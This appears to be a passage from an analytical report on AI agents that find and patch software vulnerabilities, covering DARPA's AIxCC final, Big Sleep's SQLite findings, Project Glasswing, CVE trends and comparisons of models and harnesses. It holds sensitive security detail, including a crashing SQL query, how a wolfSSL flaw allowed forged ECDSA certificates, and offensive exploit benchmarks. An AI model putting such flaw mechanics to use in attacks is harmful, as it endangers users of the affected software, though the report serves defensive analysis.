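The standings depended partly on how reliably each system ran, so they are not a ranking of methods. Team Atlanta built most of its lead late in the final, after the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori had stopped working. 42-b3yond-6ug came second on proofs but had a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches. Theori would have finished second if it had not lost 16 points for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have placed in the top three.

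The leading teams also did not simply use the strongest models. Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-range ones were good enough if people divided the problem well. It relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. Most of what went wrong in the final was ordinary engineering, which teams could still have fixed during a pause.

### What a repair cost

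Carney puts total spending in the final at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $8,350 for each of the 43 distinct planted flaws that at least one team patched. Carney's slides also give a much lower figure of about $152 per "task success".

Most of the gap comes from how DARPA counted successes. A success could be a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle, and each team's successes counted separately. If all seven teams had proved, patched and bundled the same flaw, DARPA would have counted 21 successes for one repaired flaw.

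That does not explain the whole gap. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. A scoring proof earned at least 1 point, a patch at least 3 and an assessment at least half a point, so the teams' scores could have come from at most about 700 scoring submissions, including bundles. The rest were probably repeat proofs of flaws a team had already proved. Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of one planted flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. DARPA's release also calls the $152 a cost per "competition task", which is confusing because the average team spent about $970 on each of the final's 53 challenges, five of which were unscored.

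The $8,350 is also a poor guide to what a software owner would pay, because it covers seven systems doing much the same work. Team Atlanta's own costs are a better guide. The team spent about $103,000, using 87% of its cloud budget and 59% of its model credits. Its patch points correspond to between 29 and 57 scoring patches, so each patch cost roughly $1,800 to $3,600, including the search for vulnerabilities. This excludes the cost of building the system, for which DARPA gave each finalist another $100,000 of cloud computing.

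The budget did not limit most teams. The seven teams together spent 38% of the $945,000 available, and five of them used less than a quarter of their model credits.

### What planted flaws leave out

Because the organisers planted the flaws, they could count how many the systems missed, which nobody can do for naturally occurring flaws. But the choice of flaws made the test easier in several ways. Every flaw had to cause a crash, which excluded mistakes such as showing a patient's record to the wrong hospital staff. The organisers also made most of the flaws in Wireshark and systemd easy to find, because they wanted to test patching there. A few flaws were backdoors marked with the word "flag", and a system could repair these by deleting them.

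Many of the planted flaws would not have lasted long in real software. Ordinary fuzzers found 34 of the 63 within six hours, and the organisers drew their projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. The flaws still in such projects are mostly ones that fuzzers have missed for years, so finding 86% of the planted flaws does not mean that a system would find 86% of those remaining in curl.

The contest also had no maintainers, so nobody had to understand a patch, decide whether it suited the project, or release it. Most of the waiting in the backlog argument happens at those stages.

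*CWE-bench* (October 2026) addresses one of these problems by planting a much wider range of weaknesses in real projects for agents to find and repair. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 67% of the tasks at the first attempt and 79% within four attempts. Agents therefore still can't reliably find and repair planted flaws when the flaws aren't limited to those that cause crashes.

### Real flaws after the final

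The number of real flaws found in the final can depend on what maintainers consider a flaw. Zhang and colleagues counted 25, compared with DARPA's 18. In *Hack to the Future*, Helen Woeste says engineers later reproduced 27 candidate issues, some of which did not qualify as security problems. For example, Apache POI, a Java library for reading Office files, warns users to expect any kind of exception when it processes a document. Triggering such an exception counts as a success under contest rules, but the project does not consider it a problem. Maintainers had already fixed some other issues by the time the engineers confirmed them.

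DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000. To do this, they had to adapt their systems to real flaws and make them produce readable reports.

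Several teams continued their work after the contest. According to Woeste, the Fuzzing Brain team's system found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 and had patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. These are good results for tools built for a contest, but some of the findings had yet to be fixed.

Adoption was slower outside open source. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Some operators did not see how the tools would work on their equipment, while others were interested but could not get permission. Better models would do little to solve either problem.

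### How soon ordinary tools caught up

Even in 2025, parts of the contest did not require a specialized system. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, a proof and a crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws, so it did not have to find them itself. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released before the final, it correctly repaired 33 of the flaws in at least one of three attempts. Model fees came to about $120.

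Within about a year of the final, off-the-shelf agents could do both. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, tested five combinations of agent and model on 51 flaws from the final, giving all of them the same prompts. OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* count a flaw as solved if an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts:

| Agent and model | Found | Found and fixed | Model fees per attempt |
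|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 92% | 82% | $9.52 |
| Opencode, GLM-5.1 | 84% | 69% | $1.73 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 61% | 57% | $1.55 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 59% | 55% | $1.15 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 31% | $0.91 |

On these figures, model fees for all of Opus 4.6's attempts came to less than $2,000, compared with $82,000 for the seven finalists. Both totals exclude the cost of computing time.

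The comparison overstates the newer agents' advantage. They faced only part of the original set, and they did not have to keep dozens of tasks running for six days, which most of the finalists failed to do. The organisers have also published the challenges and the finalists' systems through the AIxCC archive, so later models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would help them only with these 51 flaws. That exposure is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large, because similar agents have also done well on unpublished flaws in real software.

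Claude Code appears twice in the table, with the same prompts but different models. Opus 4.6 found and fixed 82% of the flaws, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 31%. The model therefore made a large difference without the elaborate harness, which supports the first step of the lost-tools argument. Fuzzers were still useful, though. On a larger set of 304 flaws, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 244 and the fuzzers found 80, including six that Claude Code missed.

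A pause starting now would leave defenders with all these agents, including the one that runs on the open-weight model GLM-5.1. It might delay the same drop in cost and effort for harder jobs, such as analysing the firmware of medical devices, which usually comes as machine code without its source. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for that job. If models stopped improving, defenders could still build such systems, as seven teams did with the models of 2025, but hospitals and device makers might wait longer for an off-the-shelf agent that does the same work.

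## What AI agents have found in real software

The evidence from real software consists of what agents reported, how often they were right, and how much the flaws mattered, because there are no planted flaws to count.

### Big Sleep and SQLite

Big Sleep is an agent built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind. It grew out of Naptime, a system that Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero designed to let a language model work the way a human researcher does. Naptime gives the model four tools:

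- A code browser shows the source of any function and every place that refers to it.
- A Python interpreter does calculations and builds exact inputs.
- A debugger runs the program on an input and can stop it partway to inspect its memory.
- A reporter lets the model declare success or give up.

When the model reports success, a separate controller checks that the program crashed. Glazunov and Brand found that a model did better when they started it from scratch many times, so that each attempt could follow a different idea, than when it had to consider several ideas in one attempt.

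The tools improved scores greatly, but mainly for the stronger models. On a set of small programs with buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 0.05 out of 1 when it had to answer immediately, without reasoning or running anything. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 on one attempt and 1.00 within ten. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.21 within twenty attempts, compared with 0.19 without the tools. Some of that weakness came from the instructions, which did not say that the task involved a vulnerability. Adding one sentence to say so raised the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to 0.72.

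In 2024 Google's researchers tried Big Sleep on the database engine SQLite. They gave the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed. Human researchers often work this way too, because related mistakes tend to occur near each other in a program.

Google Project Zero (2024) describes the successful run, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent first adapted a test that came with one of the changes, but the test needed an extension missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent then searched for a built-in feature that would reach the same code and settled on `generate_series`, which produces a table of numbers. Some steps later it crashed the program with one line:

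```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

SQLite numbers the columns of a table from 0 and uses −1 to mean the row's own ID. The code behind `generate_series` subtracted 1 from the column number without allowing for this, and used the resulting −2 as a position in a short array. In a normal release, SQLite would have written to memory before the start of the array, and an attacker could probably have exploited that. The agent identified the problem only vaguely until the program crashed, then explained the cause accurately. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before any official release included it.

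Google's fuzzing service had missed the flaw because its build of SQLite left out `generate_series`. The researchers fuzzed a suitable build for 150 processor-hours and still did not find the flaw. But they called their results highly experimental and thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably do at least as well. According to Lbath and colleagues, Big Sleep had reported 87 flaws by October 2026, and owners had fixed 82 of them. That is a far higher share than in programmes that send reports in bulk.

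### The flaw that attackers already had

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had discovered an SQLite flaw known only to attackers, who were about to use it (Walker, 2025, *A summer of security*). Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

A Google spokesperson says in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that Google's threat intelligence staff had found traces of a group preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify the flaw. They passed the traces to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, adds that a person doing the same job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand.

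The flaw, CVE-2025-6965, corrupted memory when a query contained more aggregate terms, such as sums and averages, than there were columns available. SQLite's developers had released a fix in late June, about two weeks before the announcement.

Google would not say who the attackers were or what traces they had left. It also refused to give SecurityWeek technical details for *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so outsiders do not know what information Big Sleep started with or how Google concluded that an attack was coming. SecurityWeek found no reports of anyone exploiting an SQLite flaw in the wild, and the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which is incomplete, listed none. The flaw and the fix are on public record, but only Google's statement supports the claim that an attack was foiled. If the account is right, people had already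 narrowed the search considerably before the agent began.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began working at a much larger scale in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

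Anthropic limited access because it judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. It wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. In May it said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It invited about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it moved the partners into a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

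Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. The tests had never run the line with the values that made it fail, which is a common reason flaws survive in programs heavily tested this way.

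*Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026), Anthropic's first progress report, reported that roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Because most of the flaws were still unfixed, Anthropic gave only the total and a few examples, so outsiders cannot check the total.

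Its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is better documented. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked part of the results by May:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, from those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Real flaws of high or critical severity | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |

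Anthropic estimated from these figures that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It applied the rate among the checked findings to all 6,202:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,873

This assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings are serious as often as the checked ones, but Anthropic did not say it picked the checked ones at random. The total would be about 2,500 if the unchecked findings were serious half as often, and 1,094 if none of them were serious. The estimate could also be too low, because it excludes the 16,817 candidates that the model rated as less serious, and the model may have underrated some of those.

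Under the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the firms' count of valid findings includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. By November 2, the number of candidates on the dashboard had risen to 37,966 (Anthropic, 2026). The firms had reviewed about one in six and found 94.2% of those valid. These later totals cover every severity and other Claude models, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the findings had improved.

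Schneier also thought there was "something fishy" about the data and complained that Anthropic had not released it. That complaint is now weaker, because Anthropic has since begun publishing a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, which lets anyone check later whether the company changed the report. It also publishes the details once the disclosure period ends, and by November the list included flaws in OpenSSL, FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. But a hash can't show that a flaw is real, and neither the hashes nor the published details cover the partners' ten thousand findings.

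The security company VulnCheck found several published entries for which a patch seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. In OpenSSL, for example, the AI security company AISLE had found a flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report. Counts of AI findings therefore include some flaws that defenders would have fixed without the model that found them. Anthropic also lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another.

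### A forged certificate

One serious finding is a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use to make secure connections. When such a device connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority vouches for the server's identity. The device checks the authority's signature on the file.

Many signatures use a method called ECDSA. The device first computes a hash of the certificate's contents, which it turns into a number e. With the signature's two numbers r and s, the authority's public key Q and a fixed public point G on an elliptic curve, it then calculates

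R = (e ÷ s)G + (r ÷ s)Q

and accepts the certificate if the first coordinate of R matches r. (The division is modular arithmetic.) Only e depends on what the certificate says, so e ties the signature to a particular bank.

According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, wolfSSL used a label inside the certificate, which an attacker controls, to decide how to compute the hash. It used the type of the authority's key to decide how to check the signature, and never checked that the label and the key type matched. If the label named Ed25519 but the authority had an ECDSA key, wolfSSL skipped the hash and passed an empty one to the ECDSA check. The check treated the empty hash as zero, so its result no longer depended on the certificate's contents, and an attacker could produce a passing signature without the authority's secret key.

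Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit that forged certificates this way. An attacker with a forged certificate could run a fake banking site that looked legitimate to the user. Claude and wolfSSL's maintainers both rated the flaw critical. MITRE's public entry, *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), is dated April 9 and lists every version from 3.12.0 until the fix in 5.9.1 as affected.

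Accepting a forged certificate does not make wolfSSL crash, so a fuzzer that detects bugs through crashes would miss this flaw. The flaw would not have qualified for DARPA's contest either. Finding it requires understanding what a signature check is for and noticing that this one can accept a forged certificate.

### From invalid reports to valid ones

Maintainers have to spend time on every report, whether it is right or wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data, has written about this problem for years. In 2025 the curl project could confirm only about 5% of the vulnerability reports it received. Stenberg complained of "AI slop", plausible reports that people had generated with a language model and sent without checking, and in January 2026 he ended curl's bounty for vulnerabilities.

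The reports then improved quickly. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates the change to around March. He calls the new situation "high quality chaos" because maintainers still have to read the many valid reports and fix the bugs. In October he still described a high volume of good reports.

Stenberg's experience also shows that a valid report can matter very little. He judged that 41 of the 45 findings in one batch from an AI scanner identified real problems, about the same share as in Anthropic's checks. But he called them trivial and wondered whether curl should keep taking part. He observed that people usually report a bug because it got in their way, while AI tends to find bugs that no user has ever run into. In May, Stenberg reported that Mythos Preview had found only one vulnerability in curl (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). The model may have been less capable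 than its publicity suggested, or there may have been little left to find in code that many people had already searched.

High accuracy is no longer limited to restricted models. Lbath and colleagues report that an outside firm checked findings from Aikido Attack, a commercial product open to anyone, and 96% were correct. They also report that 94.5% of the reports from the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on one company's code were valid. wolfSSL confirmed 97% of the reports it received. These rates don't measure how many flaws the agents missed, and they cover only systems that someone chose to evaluate. Maintainers may still get many bad reports from people who don't check findings before submitting them.

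Much of the improvement comes from running the program. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) had agents form a suspicion about a limited part of a program and then test it, and found that this greatly reduced false alarms. The university team used generally available models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It found around 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel, more than 20 of which have received CVE records so far.

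Four years of constant fuzzing had failed to find one of the kernel flaws, which was in code that sends the same packet through several network cards. The kernel copies the packet for every card except the last, which gets the original, and then frees the original's memory. If another part of the kernel adds a card at exactly that moment, the new card becomes the last one, and the kernel uses memory it has already freed. Nothing guides a fuzzer toward this flaw, because it has already reached all the code involved and only the timing is wrong. The agent worked out which functions could interfere with each other and directed the fuzzer to them.

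Finding another bug, in the core of Apple's operating systems, took less ingenuity. A comment described reusing a block of memory if it was large enough, but the line below reused the block when it was too small. The mistake was in macOS from September 2023 until March 2026. A careful reader of that line could have spotted it, but few people have time to read every line of an operating system.

### The rise in CVE records

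The public catalogue of vulnerabilities is growing faster, as we would expect if agents are finding so many flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Every type of vulnerability became more common in the catalogue, and the share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in the period from July to October 2026.

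Old flaws account for some of the growth. From July to October 2026, serious flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. This count includes only flaws that Lbath and colleagues could date to when they entered the code, which covers most Linux kernel records but only 2 to 3% of the rest. Most of the increase followed the overall rise in records, but many more serious flaws were still being found than a year earlier in code that people and fuzzers had examined for a decade.

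Only 268 records from 2025 credit an AI system with finding the vulnerability. From January to October 2026 there were 2,290, which is under 3% of the total and accounts for only about 4% of the increase. AI's real contribution is almost certainly larger, because only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, and a researcher who used Claude or GPT-5.5 can list just a personal name. A company that searches its own code with a model may also have no outside finder to credit.

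Two other patterns suggest that AI contributed more than it was credited for. Records that companies and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, after growing by no more than 1.3 times in any year since 2019. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6 times. This would be expected if owners had begun searching their own code with a much better tool. The number of people and organisations credited also rose, from 3,987 to 10,326. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, and many of them may have lacked the skill to find flaws unaided.

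Neither pattern proves what caused the increase. Six issuers, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, produced two thirds of it, so a change in how a few organisations search for or record flaws could change the total substantially. Lbath and colleagues consider the rise consistent with the arrival of AI systems but do not estimate AI's share of it.

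## Whether finding more flaws needs a better model

The most striking evidence that newer models find more comes from Firefox. Firefox 148, released in February 2026, contained fixes for 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that Firefox 150, released eight weeks later, contained fixes for 271 found during Mozilla's testing of Mythos Preview. Anthropic correctly describes this as more than ten times as many, but much besides the model changed between the two searches.

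### Two searches of Firefox

Anthropic's researchers ran the first search from outside Mozilla. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how they started with the JavaScript engine, which they could study on its own, and then moved on to other parts of the browser. Opus 4.6 reported a real flaw after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and filed it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then asked them to send everything in bulk without checking it first, which helps explain why only 22 of the 112 reports counted as vulnerabilities. Mozilla still had to call in several engineering teams to deal with them, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

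Mozilla ran the second search itself, using a harness its engineers had built in the meantime on top of their fuzzing systems, as *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes. The engineers first watched Opus 4.6 in a terminal as it looked for ways out of the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page from taking over the rest of the browser. Once they had tuned the prompts, they ran many jobs in parallel on separate virtual machines, with each job searching one file for bugs. They also connected the harness to Mozilla's systems for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and shipping fixes, and then switched the model to Mythos Preview.

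Mythos Preview therefore had a more developed harness and the help of people who knew the code. It may also have had far more computing power, but neither company's account gives the amount used in either search.

Mozilla rated 14 of the first 22 vulnerabilities as high severity, and 180 of the later 271, so the number of serious flaws found also rose about thirteenfold. Mythos Preview was at a disadvantage because it searched second, after Opus 4.6 had already removed some of the flaws that were easiest for a model to find.

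Mozilla's figures for April allow a rough comparison of models within one harness. Apart from the 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview, Mozilla's staff found 111 of the security bugs they fixed that month. About a third of the 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models in the same harness, and a third from older methods such as fuzzing. That makes roughly 308 for Mythos Preview and 37 for the other models, a ratio of about eight. The ratio can't be taken as a measure of the model alone, because Mozilla was evaluating Mythos Preview and probably ran it much more, and the other models had already had some weeks to find what they could.

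Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques for using them. Its engineers had tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in earlier years but gave up on using them at scale because too many of the reports were false. They write that this changed when they had a harness that could build and run a test for each suspected bug. They also report that a model upgrade improves every stage, from finding a bug to writing the test and explaining the cause. They have swapped models inside a working harness, which gives their view more weight than Schneier's denial that Mythos Preview had any advantage.

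The research organisation Epoch AI looked at the wider public record in June 2026. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, its researchers found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits. They could not tell how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities, because spending on searches had surged at the same time.

### What agents could do before Mythos Preview

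Lbath and colleagues, three of whom are affiliated with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examined how much of the work agents had done without help and how often their results were correct. On their autonomy scale, a system at A0 contributes nothing, and one at A1 only advises. At A2 it carries out steps that a person sets. At A3 it plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck. At A4 it needs no such help, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets.

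With the greeting server, an A3 agent might find the unchecked copy once someone had compiled the server and got it running. An A4 agent would also compile the server itself. A person can check the results afterwards without lowering the agent's level, because Lbath and colleagues use such checks to grade correctness.

The correctness grade depends on the share of delivered results that the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer accepts. At C0 most results are wrong, and at C1 most are right. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. C3 requires the same precision on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years.

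Lbath and colleagues had AI agents collect and score the evidence from more than 50,000 sources, and two of the authors reviewed every dated step. For discovery, the main steps were these:

| Level | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A3, C2 | May 2025 | Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs that RepoAudit reported |
| A4, C1 | June 2025 | Bounty programmes judged 72% of 886 reports from XBOW's agent genuine |
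| A4, C2 | August 2025 | 97% of an agent's reported zero-days in Android apps held up |
| A4, C1, open weights | April 2026 | Chrome confirmed flaws from an agent running on Kimi K2.5 |
| A4, C3 | May 2026 | Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of the Mythos Preview findings they checked |
| A4, C2, open weights | October 2026 | 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports on one codebase held up |

Agents were therefore searching real software on their own, with expert precision, eight months before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners. This is good evidence that automated discovery did not begin with the restricted models. It is weaker evidence on whether a better model finds more flaws, because the grade doesn't count the flaws a system misses, so an agent that reports ten obvious flaws and stops can reach C2.

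The 94.5% precision figure for open-weight models comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which tested many models on the same code. The most precise model in the study was one of those that found the fewest flaws. The version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that scored 94.5% found 50 security flaws per run on average, while GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, found 121 with 85% precision. An earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro found 69, but about a quarter of its reports were wrong.

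Only Mythos Preview has reached the C3 grade, and only selected partners could use that model at the time. But weaker models had already found flaws in heavily examined code. Opus 4.6 found them in Firefox, which Anthropic chose because it is one of the best-tested open-source projects, and the university team that searched the Linux kernel with generally available models found flaws that years of fuzzing had missed. Opus 4.6 falls far short of C3 on Firefox because four out of five of its reports were not vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview's clearest documented advantage in well-audited code is therefore that people waste less time on its reports.

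### How far open-weight models lag behind

If open-weight models soon match closed ones, defenders and attackers will both keep getting better tools for as long as open-weight developers go on working. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, including the UK government's AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI in *Open-weight models*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers work by Lyptus Research. Lbath and colleagues made their own estimate and cite one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST.

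| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | Record scores on twelve security benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities, as of October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of the offensive tasks that models can complete | About 5.7 months |
| AISI | Two open-weight models of 2026 and earlier closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
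| CAISI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM-5.3 and the best US models | About 4 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Lbath and colleagues fitted one trend to the record scores of closed models and another to those of open-weight models, then measured how much later the open-weight trend reached the same score, which gave a delay of 5.4 to 10 months. Their data start in 2024, so this figure includes a time when the gap was wider. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and found a shorter one only in 2026.

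How far GLM-5.2 trails closed models also depends on the kind of task. AISI identified the closed model with the most similar results to GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026, and counted the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding flaws and reverse-engineering programs, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Lbath and colleagues combine AISI's and Epoch AI's results into a single range of 4 to 7 months, which hides the difference between the two kinds of task.

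GLM-5.3 shows an even larger difference between tasks. Its developer, Z.ai, reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, which suggests no lag on this task. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

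An overall figure therefore depends on the mix of tests. CAISI combines many tasks into one scale. According to NIST's (2026) assessment of GLM-5.2, 400 points on that scale correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. For Kimi K3, CAISI had results from only one cyber benchmark, with 41 tasks about writing exploits, so NIST gives that estimate a wider margin of error. CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones, which in practice is close to, but not the same as, comparing open models with closed ones.

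AISI warned in July that its figure could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made. GLM-5.3 came out the next month, four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts on a test of attacks on browser engines, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

Adoption takes longer than the benchmarks suggest. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models were first recorded finding flaws unattended, with expert precision, almost 14 months after the first system of any kind. They treat this as an upper limit, because they can date a capability only once someone has used a model on real software and published the results. The evidence suggests that the models themselves are perhaps four to eight months apart at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting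 them.

### Separating the model from the harness and the budget

A better model, better agent software or more computing power can each lead to more flaws being found. Galea Curmi and Wilde come closest to separating these causes. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on a single program, a gateway that passes requests to language models. It had about 150 files worth investigating. Its flaws were not public, so no model could have memorised them.

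Every model ran in the same open-source harness, DeepSec. Simple pattern matching picks out suspicious files, an agent investigates each file, and the same model rechecks its findings in a fresh session. Galea Curmi and Wilde matched reports of the same flaw, reviewed them, and tried to confirm them with a working proof. Over two runs each, the models together found 265 distinct security flaws.

The study includes successive versions of several models, each pair with the same agent software, so the effect of an upgrade is visible:

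| Older model | Flaws per run | Newer model | Flaws per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 71.5 | GLM-5.3 | 121.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 65.0 | Opus 5 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, earlier version | 69.0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, later version | 50.0 |

GLM improved by 69%, GPT and Opus improved by 10 to 18%, and DeepSeek found fewer flaws but made far fewer false reports. Opus did not improve steadily, since the version in between, Opus 4.8, found only 49.5. Results vary a lot from run to run, so the small differences may mean little. Most of these gains are worthwhile, but they are far smaller than the tenfold rise in Firefox. However, the study did not include Mythos Preview, and a gateway written in TypeScript is an easier target than a browser that experts have examined for twenty years.

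The same researchers then tested four of the models with three different prompts. One was short and only asked for vulnerabilities. Another was DeepSec's detailed prompt, which included categories of flaw and advice on avoiding false alarms. The last added a map of which functions call one another and where outside data flows.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
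| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the change from the first column to the last, which nearly doubles the yield of Gemma, a small model, but doesn't improve GPT-5.5's. The middle column seems more useful to a defender. The detailed prompt alone helped every model, and it more than doubled GLM-5.1's yield, bringing it close to what GPT-5.5 found with the short prompt. Adding the map to that prompt helped only Gemma.

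In Google's 2024 Naptime experiments, tools mostly helped the stronger models. This looks like the opposite result because Naptime tested a different kind of help. It let models run programs, and the weak models of that time could make little use of this. In 2026 even the small models worked as agents from the start, and the experiment changed only what they knew about the code, which a strong model can usually work out for itself.

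Some of the harness's benefit came from extra spending. With the detailed prompt, GLM-5.1 found 2.3 times as many flaws, but the cost of a run rose more than fivefold, from about $13 to $71. These costs are approximate and mix actual bills with estimates from list prices, but a prompt that makes an agent examine a file more thoroughly will usually make it use more computing power.

Running the same model again can find many more flaws. GLM-5.3 found 121 flaws in an average run and 160 across two, about a third more for twice the price. The other models found another 105 that it missed. By the study's figures, all 48 runs cost about $2,600 in model fees, or roughly $10 for each distinct flaw, excluding the cost of review. Each repeated search finds fewer new flaws, but few organisations have run anywhere near two dozen models over their code.

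Lyptus Research found a similar effect on offensive tasks. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With ten million, it could complete tasks of 10.5 hours. The researchers estimate that this measure doubles every 5.7 months as models improve, so five times the budget was worth

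log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. The tasks covered more than finding flaws, and another fivefold increase might buy less. But on this evidence, a defender facing a year-long pause could make up much of the lost improvement by spending more, at least for a while.

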